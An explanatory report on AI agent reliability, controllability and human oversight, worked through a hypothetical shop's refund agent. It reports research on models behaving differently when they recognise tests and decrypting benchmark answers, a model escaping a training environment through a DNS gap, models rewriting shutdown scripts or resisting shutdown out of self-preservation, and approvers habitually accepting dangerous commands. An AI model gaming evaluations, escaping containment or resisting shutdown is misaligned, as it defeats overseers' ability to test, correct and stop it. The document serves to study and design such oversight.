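Whether the overall improvement in reliability counts as small depends on the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy was 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku and 71.1% for GPT-5.5, while reliability was 0.69 and 0.84. But reliability had much less room to rise because it started higher. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 2.9, and reliability's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 fell by a factor of about 1.9. On this scale, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

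In late November 2026 the Princeton University tracker still listed the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so these results do not cover later models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Limits and objections

The study used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and only one scaffold for each. A different scaffold could produce a different profile. The safety scores depend on an AI judge, which can make mistakes. The researchers set randomness to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy. The study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so a good robustness score is no evidence that the refund agent would resist a customer trying to trick it.

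One objection is that models will become reliable once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that reliability stops mattering at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision. For the shop, that range runs from ten failed cases a month to one every ten months. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy, but this is a judgment about future progress that their data cannot settle.

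They also consider whether slow progress might still be fast enough. If the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. But they expect progress to slow, because going from 99% to 99.9% may be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Another objection is that some of these qualities are undesirable in some products. A brainstorming assistant, for example, is useless if it is so consistent that it produces the same ideas every time. The researchers reply that users can drop or reweight any quality that doesn't suit their purpose. That is reasonable, but a seller could also choose the weights that make its own agent look best, so a shop comparing agents should settle on the weights before it sees the scores.

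### Why rare failures need so many runs

Suppose the shop wants to show that a serious failure, such as the agent sending a customer's address to a stranger, happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, or less than once a month. If it tests the agent and sees no such failure, how many test cases does it need?

If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is the value of p for which

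(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean record over 1,000 cases shows that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 30 failures a month at the shop's volume. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, or three months of its entire business. If one case fails, it needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

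The rule of three gives a much tighter limit than the general bound for the old classifier because it uses the observed failure rate of zero. With no errors in 1,000 requests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 3.9%, and it would take about 150 million error-free requests to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

Even so, testing alone soon becomes impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets this target would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation standards therefore also require evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software.

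Like the classifier's bound, the rule holds only if the agent stays the same and the cases are independent and resemble real ones. Changing the prompt after 20,000 cases therefore restarts the count. Running 1,000 saved requests 30 times each produces 30,000 runs, but they mostly show how the agent behaves on those 1,000 requests. Similarly, an agent that broke no rule on the 26 τ-bench tasks, however often it repeated them, could still break one on up to about 11% of new tasks of the same kind. Testers can find failures sooner by choosing unusually difficult cases, but the failure rate on those cases is not the rate in use.

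Finally, the record includes only the failures that someone notices. If the shop's checks catch only half of them, n cases with no detected failures support an upper limit of about 6/n on the failure rate, and the number of cases required rises from 30,000 to 60,000.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that such calculations yet make sense for agents in general. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. This definition requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions. An agent that browses the web can face almost any situation, and people may disagree about whether a correct result reached unsafely counts as a failure. The refund agent is easier to assess because it has few tools, a written policy and a steady supply of real requests to sample from.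 The shop can use the rule for a specific failure, such as a misdirected email, provided it gathers new evidence when conditions change.

### When a model recognises the test

Even 30,000 realistic cases could mislead the shop if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. When researchers say that a model "suspects" a test, they mean that its reasoning or internal activity contains signs of treating the situation as a test.

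It is easy to leave clues that a task is a test. When Rabanser and colleagues audited their own GAIA set-up, they found the benchmark's name in some file paths. Agents could also open a file that held the answers, or find copies online. The researchers closed these gaps before producing their final results. For the shop, clues might include invented customer names or a test mailbox that replies within a second.

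A hypothetical example shows how far this could mislead the shop. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of the cases it treats as tests and 2% of those it treats as real. Suppose it also treats 90% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests. The violation rate will then be 0.29% in testing and 1.81% in use, so the shop would expect 29 violations a month and get 181. More testing would only measure the 0.29% more precisely.

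The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found signs of evaluation awareness in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the cases examined, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

The 96% figure does not show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. It also gives no rate for ordinary work. Alignment evaluations often place a model in contrived situations, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would suspect a test when handling a routine refund. If it raised the same possibility in 96% of real tasks, the suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use, and the test results might still apply to real use.

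Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it uses a stricter criterion. cheema reports that an AI judge scored the records of Anthropic's automated audits, using evidence from inside the model. The judge found that test awareness had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of them, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. This is some evidence that test awareness affects behaviour. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for test awareness.

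*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect more directly. The experiment used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and the only change was an added line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose the prompt change that had been most revealing in earlier work, and calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also a stronger cue than the model's own suspicion. Still, the result shows that one model's test behaviour can depend heavily on whether it is told about the test.

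The same ambiguity can make it hard to tell why newer models do better on tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one set of tests because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

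Ability scores can also be affected when a model recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can find information on the web.

The shop can test the agent on live requests, which a model's developer often cannot do. For a trial period, the agent could handle real cases by proposing payments and emails for staff to carry out. The requests would then contain none of the usual signs of an invented test, though the approval step might itself be a clue. The shop could also add a line about testing to a random half of the cases and compare the violation rates. A difference would show that the agent responds to that line, but equal rates would not rule out a response to subtler cues.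 The trial could also miss rare violations. If the agent breaks a rule in 1 of 10,000 cases, a month of live requests has about a 37% chance of containing no violation.

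## Controllability: observing, steering, stopping and taking over

No practical test can rule out every rare violation, so the shop also needs a way to intervene while the refund agent is working. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 8200, defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. A controllable system represents its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it accepts and executes instructions that change that state. A manager supervising the refund agent therefore needs both a live view of open cases and a way to pause the agent.

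### The vocabulary of control

ISO/IEC define six terms that the shop will need:

- A controller is an authorized person, or another agent outside the system, that performs a control. The shop's controller could be a shift manager or a simple program that pauses the agent when refunds suddenly rise.
- A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can intervene, such as a switch or a software function.
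- The span of control is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. To block a wrong refund, the manager needs the switch for payments. The switch for new cases would not help.
- Transfer of control is a change of controller. When the evening manager takes over the pause button from the day manager, control passes between them even if neither presses it.
- The cost of control covers the resources an intervention uses and its outside effects. If cases arrive evenly around the clock, pausing the refund agent for an hour delays about 14 customers.
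- A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe.

A system can fail at its job without entering an unsafe state. In ISO/IEC's example, a system for evaluating loans blocks one because it wrongly predicts that the borrower won't repay. A system can also be unsafe while working exactly as specified.

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems through their inputs, controllability is a much stronger property. A system has it if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. Take a linear system with n state variables, where x is the state, u is the input, and the matrices A and B describe how each affects the next state:

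xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

This system is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Roughly, the inputs must be able to move every variable independently, either directly or through their effects on other variables.

The refund agent can't meet this standard, because once an email has gone out, no input can return the shop to a state in which it hasn't. But the shop only needs to be able to reach one of a few acceptable states, such as "paused with no payment in progress", from wherever the agent is. It also has to do so by a deadline, which the control-theory definition doesn't include.

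Controllability also differs from predictability and obedience, though people easily confuse them. The shop may be able to predict that its agent will mishandle partial refunds and still have no way to interrupt one. Obedience concerns how the model responds to instructions. If a stop order works only because the model complies, the shop's control depends on how the developer trained the model. ISO/IEC instead describe a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one outside it that controls it.

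The third is constraint, which rules out certain actions in advance, while control allows someone to deal with a situation that nobody foresaw. Such situations are likely because, as ISO/IEC point out, developers cannot list every output of a deep learning model beforehand.

### The refund agent as a state machine

A state machine models a system as a finite number of states with transitions between them. The refund agent needs six states for each case. A controller can move a case from any of the first four states to "paused" or "stopped", so the table leaves those transitions out.

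| State | What is happening | Usual next state | Control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No work is under way, or the agent is waiting for a customer's reply | Planning | A switch that holds new cases and replies |
| Planning | The model is producing the next step | Acting, awaiting approval or idle | A message from staff that changes the plan |
| Acting | A tool call is running | Planning | A gateway that can hold or refuse tool calls |
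| Awaiting approval | A refund above $200 is on hold | Acting if staff approve, planning if they refuse | The approval screen |
| Paused | No new tool calls run, but the case record is intact | Planning, or a person takes over the case | Buttons to resume or take over |
| Stopped | The process has ended and its access keys no longer work | Idle, after a restart | A restart that only an engineer can perform |

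ISO/IEC recommend that each state last long enough to be tested and that qualified people be able to observe it. The "acting" state is hard to test and observe because a tool call may finish in half a second. A dashboard that refreshes once a minute will almost never show such a call.

Whether it is safe to stop an agent depends on when the stop comes. Suppose an engineer stops the agent just after it has sent the $210 refund for the espresso machine to the payment provider, but before the order record shows the payment. The money is on its way, but the record shows that the customer has received only the earlier $30. A member of staff who picks up the case the next morning could reasonably pay the $210 again. The case remains in an unsafe state until somebody checks with the provider.

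An atomic operation, which either happens completely or not at all, would avoid this problem, but it is hard to arrange because the payment and the order record are in different companies' systems. It is more practical to give each refund a unique reference, so that the provider recognises a repeated request and ignores it.

The shop could also offer two kinds of stop. A gentle stop lets the current tool call finish and then blocks the next one. A hard stop cuts off the current call. This is better when that call is the problem, but someone then has to check what the agent left unfinished.

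### Whether a stop can come in time

A stop prevents irreversible harm only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_halt < t_harm

The three times on the left are consecutive. Detection time runs from the agent's first wrong step until someone or something notices, decision time from then until a controller orders a halt, and halt time from the order until the agent stops. On the right, t_harm is the time from the agent's first wrong step until the harm becomes irreversible.

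OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions in that time, enough for the refund agent to finish two eight-step cases and start a third.

In ordinary use the refund agent is much slower, averaging one tool call every 32 seconds (80,000 a month), so a 35-second delay would usually let through only about one more call. The larger number matters when the agent is clearing a backlog or is stuck in a loop, which is also when a manager might want to stop it.

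The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect a problem and decide how to respond, which can be far longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

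Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model acted every two seconds:

| Stage | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 15 minutes | 450 |
| Before a person acknowledged it | 3 minutes | 90 |
| Before the manual stop | 2.5 hours | 4,500 |
| Before a stop, had a 35-second halt worked | 35 seconds | 17 |

A working halt would have prevented nearly 4,500 actions. About 540 others happened before anyone could have ordered a halt, and cutting the time it takes to halt from 35 seconds to five would have prevented only another 15. Once a halt works, faster detection usually helps more than a faster halt.

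The failed shutdown also shows why a control system has to cope with its own faults. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other parts of its infrastructure fail, and if Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops. A fault in the control system therefore interrupts work that had nothing wrong with it. Such a fault could also cut off one of the refund agent's payments halfway, so the shop needs unique refund references even if its staff never press the stop button.

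### How to test the controls

A shop that has never used its pause button knows very little about whether the button works. ISO/IEC distinguish functional from non-functional testing of controllability. For a pause button, a functional test checks whether the agent pauses, and a non-functional test checks how quickly it pauses under heavy load.

In a stop or pause drill, testers give the command without warning and measure the time until the last tool call. They need to repeat this in every state, including halfway through a refund, and with parts of the system deliberately broken. The slowest result matters more than the average, because an average of five seconds can hide an occasional stop that takes ten minutes. By the rule of three, 60 successful drills in a row show with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than about 5% of the time under similar conditions. Showing that it fails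 less than 1% of the time takes about 300.

A takeover test transfers a half-finished case to a member of staff. In the espresso machine case, the person would have to discover that the customer has already received $30 and has sent a photograph. Testers could compare how long staff take, and how often they get the amount right, with cases that staff handled from the start. If takeovers produce more errors, the agent's case record is probably missing something. (Whether staff have the time and attention to take over is a separate matter from whether the software lets them.)

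Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. To test it, the shop could let the agent complete twenty cases on a copy of its systems, roll them back and look for differences. Notes on an order should return to their earlier wording. Rollback can't undo a completed payment, so the shop has to offset it with a new transaction or ask the customer for the money. The agent's memory also needs to be rolled back. If the agent has saved a false note about a courier and the shop restores only the orders, the agent will repeat its mistakes.

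Agents that delegate need a further test, in which testers revoke the sub-agents' access keys and check whether the sub-agents' next tool calls fail. Some keys stay valid until they expire, even after an administrator cancels the account behind them. With a 15-minute expiry, a sub-agent that calls a tool every two seconds could make up to 450 more calls.

### Whether models comply with shutdown

These tests cover the mechanisms around the model. Researchers have also tested whether models themselves comply when told to shut down, but they disagree about what the results mean.

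*ShutdownMod* (2026) provides some of the most useful figures because its tests are based on ordinary work. It inserted shutdown requests into agents' tasks and gave the agents a way to check the signature on each request. Across seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (bug-fixing tasks) and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). The rate was 1.4% in recorded conversations from real developer work. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine but kept working.

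The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen's rate rose from 0.9% on the bug-fixing tasks to 11.7% on the command-line tasks, while four of the seven models stayed at or below 1.1% on both. An organization therefore can't assume that a model will comply in one kind of work because it complies in another.

Rates are much higher in tests where completing a task conflicts with being shut down. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes an assessment by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, in which V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but could not change the findings. The tests ran without added safeguards, and the researchers stress that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in live use.

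Researchers disagree about whether models that avoided shutdown in experiments had clear instructions. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a task, and the models learned that a shutdown would interrupt it. Some kept working. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this is unsurprising because the models had no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more than the task. When the researchers clarified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still avoided it 67% of the time. When they added that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", the rate fell to 2%.

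Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some systems and situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Both readings fit the numbers. The drop from 67% to 2% suggests that clear wording helps a lot but, with 2% remaining, isn't enough to rely on for assurance.

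Researchers also disagree about why agents resist. Some blame unfinished work or unclear instructions, and others find evidence that agents try to avoid their own replacement. *SurvAIval* (2026) found both. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the episodes with self-preserving behaviour, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. These stated reasons may not be the causes of the behaviour. When a coding agent was asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preserving behaviour in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes.

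The clinic result makes a single "resistance rate" hard to interpret, because the rate could count both an agent that warns that a deletion will destroy a clinic's records and waits for an answer, as a good employee would, and an agent that secretly copies itself elsewhere. *SurvAIval* also found that different changes to the situation reduced different kinds of resistance. Lowering the stakes cut the share of episodes in which agents cited their own fate from 10% to 3%, but the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Fixing one cause of resistance may therefore leave the other in place.

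Microsoft has drafted a code for its models that requires them to accept shutdown. The requirement is sensible, but evidence that a model follows it has to come from tests like those above. As with other behaviour, a model might comply more often when it recognises a test.

The shop should be able to stop the agent without the model's cooperation. If a stop order cancels the payment key and ends the process, it works whatever text the model produces. The agent also must not be able to edit the stop mechanism, because a shutdown script that the agent can rewrite is not an independent control. The model's compliance is then a second layer of protection, which matters most for agents skilled enough to find gaps in the first.

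An agent that obeyed every request would let any customer shut down the service by writing "stop all other refunds" in a complaint. The definition of a controller includes the word "authorized" because of this risk, and *ShutdownMod* checks signatures for the same reason.

### Finding missing and late control actions

Drills test the controls that an organization already has, but they are a poor way to discover missing ones. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding missing controls. It treats accidents as failures of control as well as component failures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI.

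"Loss of control" is used here in the STPA sense, meaning that a system leaves the limits its operators set for it. For the shop, a single wrong refund could be a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase more narrowly, for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

The method has four steps. Applied to the loop between the shift manager and the refund agent, they look like this:

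1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that can lead to them. The loss is money that the shop did not owe. The hazard is an agent that is issuing refunds from the wrong order records.
2. Draw the control structure. The manager sends a pause command to the gateway, the gateway blocks the agent's tool calls, and a dashboard shows the manager what the agent has paid.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
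4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

STPA looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. For the pause command, they could be:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The command never comes | The agent refunds the wrong orders all night and the manager does not pause it |
| The command itself does harm | The manager pauses the agent between a payment and the update to the order record |
| The command comes too early or too late | The manager pauses the agent after the wrong refunds have reached customers |
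| The command ends too soon | The manager resumes the agent before engineers have corrected the records |

In the last step, Barrett and colleagues consider each part of the loop in turn. The sensor could delay a pause if the dashboard updates only once an hour. The controller could misread the situation if the manager assumes that a rise in refunds comes from a holiday sale. The actuator, which carries out the command, could act late if the gateway queues the pause behind 200 tool calls. Each cause leads to a requirement that the shop can test, such as "the gateway handles pause commands before anything else".

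In all of these examples, a hazard can arise without a broken part. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI component can also create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it to.

STPA does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, and its results depend on how well the analysts know the system. The adapted framework also covers only a simple control loop during operation. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. The framework suits the current refund agent, but would need more work if the shop added sub-agents.

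### Stop orders that miss sub-agents

Suppose the shop adds a sub-agent that checks for fraud and can block customers' accounts. It runs on another server with its own access key. A manager sees that the refund agent is misreading orders and stops it. The refund agent's process ends, but the sub-agent is outside the stop button's span of control, so it continues to block the accounts of customers whom the refund agent had wrongly reported.

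Short-lived keys are one solution. The scaffold could give the sub-agent a key that expires after 60 seconds and renew it only while the refund agent is running. After a stop, a sub-agent that acts every two seconds could take at most 30 more actions. A shorter expiry would reduce that number, but brief network faults would interrupt legitimate work more often.

A controller can also use a central register of running agents. OpenAI connects every research workload that runs a model to Control Room, so a controller doesn't have to trace which agent started which. The shop can do the same for agents on its own servers, but if an agent belongs to its payment provider, the shop can only cut off that agent's access to the shop's systems.

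Stopping every agent does not undo their effects. TechSpot reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved compromised accounts across four services. Halting the models alone would not have secured those accounts. A complete stop procedure therefore includes a list of what the agents have accessed or changed, which someone has to compile from the records of their tool calls.

### Actions that nobody can undo

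An email cannot be undone once it leaves the shop. If the agent mistakenly sends a customer's address to a stranger, t_harm is close to zero, and no detector or stop button will be fast enough.

The shop can change this by holding each outgoing email for 20 minutes, which gives a controller time to cancel it. The alert and acknowledgement times from OpenAI's September incident, plus a 35-second halt, add up to 18 minutes and 35 seconds, just within the 20-minute limit. The stop also has to empty the queue of waiting emails, since halting the agent alone would not prevent them from being sent.

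Card refunds often take days to arrive, so few customers would notice a further 20-minute delay. But a support agent that chats with customers live could not hold its replies for that long, so the shop would have to prevent the worst replies in advance.

A delay also helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. If the agent has saved a false note about a courier, each later refund may look normal, and weeks could pass before anyone sees the pattern. By then most of the money would be gone. The shop could still stop the agent, but only a preset limit on its payouts would have kept the loss small.

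## When a human supervisor can serve as a control

A preset payout limit works even if nobody is watching, but the approval step and the pause button rely on a person who notices that something is wrong. Supervisability describes whether that person has the understanding, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour. It depends on the person as well as the agent. An experienced clerk with ten refunds to check may be able to supervise the refund agent, while a new employee with two hundred may not.

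Richard and colleagues draw on research into how people work with machines, which points to four conditions:

- An accurate picture. The supervisor knows what the agent is doing, what it will probably do next and where it tends to fail. In the espresso machine case, the approver has to know about the earlier $30 refund.
- Authority. The approver can refuse a refund, and a manager can pause the agent without first asking permission.
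- Time. The supervisor can act before the harm is done.
- A manageable load. There are few enough decisions for the supervisor to think about each one.

The last two conditions often fail together. If 100 large refunds arrive on the day after a holiday and the approver has an hour to review them, each gets 36 seconds. Richard and colleagues describe a military example, in which an agent reassigns units faster as the fighting speeds up, so officers have the least time for each decision when decisions matter most. They identify supervisability as a problem but leave its assessment to later work, because assessing it requires experiments with people.

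### Approval, supervision and review

People can approve an agent's actions in advance, watch it work and step in, or review its work afterwards. Approval can prevent any mistake that the approver recognises. Live supervision prevents only mistakes that somebody notices in time to stop or pause the agent. Review comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent repeats of it. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend that actions reviewed only afterwards be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

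*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an approval request that arrives after an irreversible action is just a notification. Some oversight also happens before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines software developers, lists setting limits and drawing up a joint plan as forms of oversight, along with live monitoring and later review.

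The cost of these arrangements varies enormously at the refund agent's volume.

| What staff do | Number a month | Time for each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every tool call | 80,000 | 30 seconds | 667 |
| Approve every refund and email | 30,000 | 30 seconds | 250 |
| Approve refunds above $200 | 500 | 2 minutes | 17 |
| Watch the agent around the clock | – | – | 720 |
| Review a sample of finished cases | 200 | 3 minutes | 10 |

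The second row assumes that three of every eight calls change something, as in the espresso machine case. Approving every call would take four minutes per case and require more than four full-time employees.

Sampling takes little review time but is likely to miss rare errors. A sample of 200 cases has an 87% chance of including at least one error of a type that affects 1 case in 100, but only an 18% chance if the error affects 1 case in 1,000.

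### What automation does to attention

The arithmetic holds only if people use the 30 seconds they spend on a decision well. Decades of research on automation give reasons to doubt that they do. Operators can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them and what it means. According to Richard and colleagues, people who only monitor a system detect failures later and then need time to work out what state it is in.

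*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. Richard and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but that people know less about the situation and recover less well when the automation fails.

A related problem is that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system needs help. Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it applies to AI agents too. For example, a clerk who has not calculated a partial refund for a year may no longer think to look for one.

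### Habitual approval of agents' actions

Recent measurements on AI agents are consistent with this worry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from the company's coding agent. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

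An automated check, which uses a model to judge each proposed action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures while making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects. Even early in a session, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from a long run of prompts can't fully explain the approvals.

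Many users stop approving individual actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users ran the coding agent with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. They seem to have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works. That may be a sensible use of their time, although the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

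Turning off approvals can put users' files at risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

Supervisors also miss errors when they do look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks provided, but participants had been told in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't rely on supervisors' stated confidence to identify those who miss errors.

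A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Habits may also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers of agent-written code through 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories did not rise, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the data best, but they did not measure code quality directly. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved,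 some of the extra approvals were deserved.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

The shop would have the same difficulty with its own records. Suppose staff approve 485 of the 500 large refunds in a month, or 97%. At least three quite different situations would produce this figure:

| | Wrong requests | Wrong requests refused | Correct requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive approver | 15 | 15 | 0 |
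| Poor agent, inattentive approver | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Faultless agent, mistaken approver | 0 | 0 | 15 |

In the second situation, 35 wrong refunds go out. The general relation is

A = (1 − w)(1 − f) + w(1 − c)

where A is the approval rate, w is the share of requests that are wrong, f is the share of correct requests that the approver refuses, and c is the share of wrong requests that the approver catches. The shop knows only A, so it can't work out the other three.

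The shop could estimate c by seeding the queue with errors. Each month it could add 20 invented requests, such as a full refund on an order that has already been partly refunded. The scaffold would block these payments whatever the approver decided. If the approver refuses 12 of the 20 requests, the estimated catch rate is 60%. With only 20 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Five months of seeding with the same catch rate would narrow it to about 50–70%.

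Recording rejections helps with the other unknowns. Richard and colleagues consider it essential to measure how often operators reject a recommendation and to document why. If another employee then checks each rejected refund, the shop learns which refusals were mistakes. Suppose 15 genuine refusals in a month turn out to be right. If the operator catches 60% of wrong requests, there were probably about 25 in total, so about 10 got through.

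If the seeds are easier to spot than real errors, this estimate will overstate how many real errors the approver catches. Seeds also need to arrive at random intervals, because catching one may make the approver more alert for the next. Staff who know about the seeds may also become more careful, which is welcome as long as the shop keeps using seeds.

### Meaningful human control

A good catch rate does not show that the right people are in control or that the agent acts for the right reasons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons.

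The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Suppose the shop gives refunds because customers should not have to pay for broken goods. Its agent tracks this reason if a photograph of a cracked tank changes the decision and an angry tone does not. The shop can test this by changing one detail of a case at a time.

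Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The head of customer service could meet this condition. A temporary worker who clicks "approve" without knowing how the agent works does not, even if they were the last person to see the refund. (Who would be legally to blame is a separate matter.)

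Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A manager who sets the refund policy, knows the agent's weaknesses and rarely sees a case could have more meaningful control than a clerk who approves all 80,000 tool calls. Adding a person to the process is therefore not enough. The shop still has to decide whose reasons take priority when customers want fast refunds and the finance team wants fewer fraudulent ones. The conditions also don't require anyone to be able to intervene in time.

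### Is approval worth having?

Mitchell and colleagues think that much human oversight exists in name only. Approvers face more information than they can absorb, and long use of AI weakens the skills they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers train models on careless human feedback. They still want people to oversee agents, but with deliberate pauses at important moments, rotation of reviewers, training to recognise fatigue, and regular practice at the underlying work.

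Shavit and colleagues argue for requiring human approval of some actions, such as a large irreversible payment, because these are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. They recognise that approvers who must decide quickly can end up approving actions without properly reviewing them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether approval works better when it is required less often and at better-chosen points.

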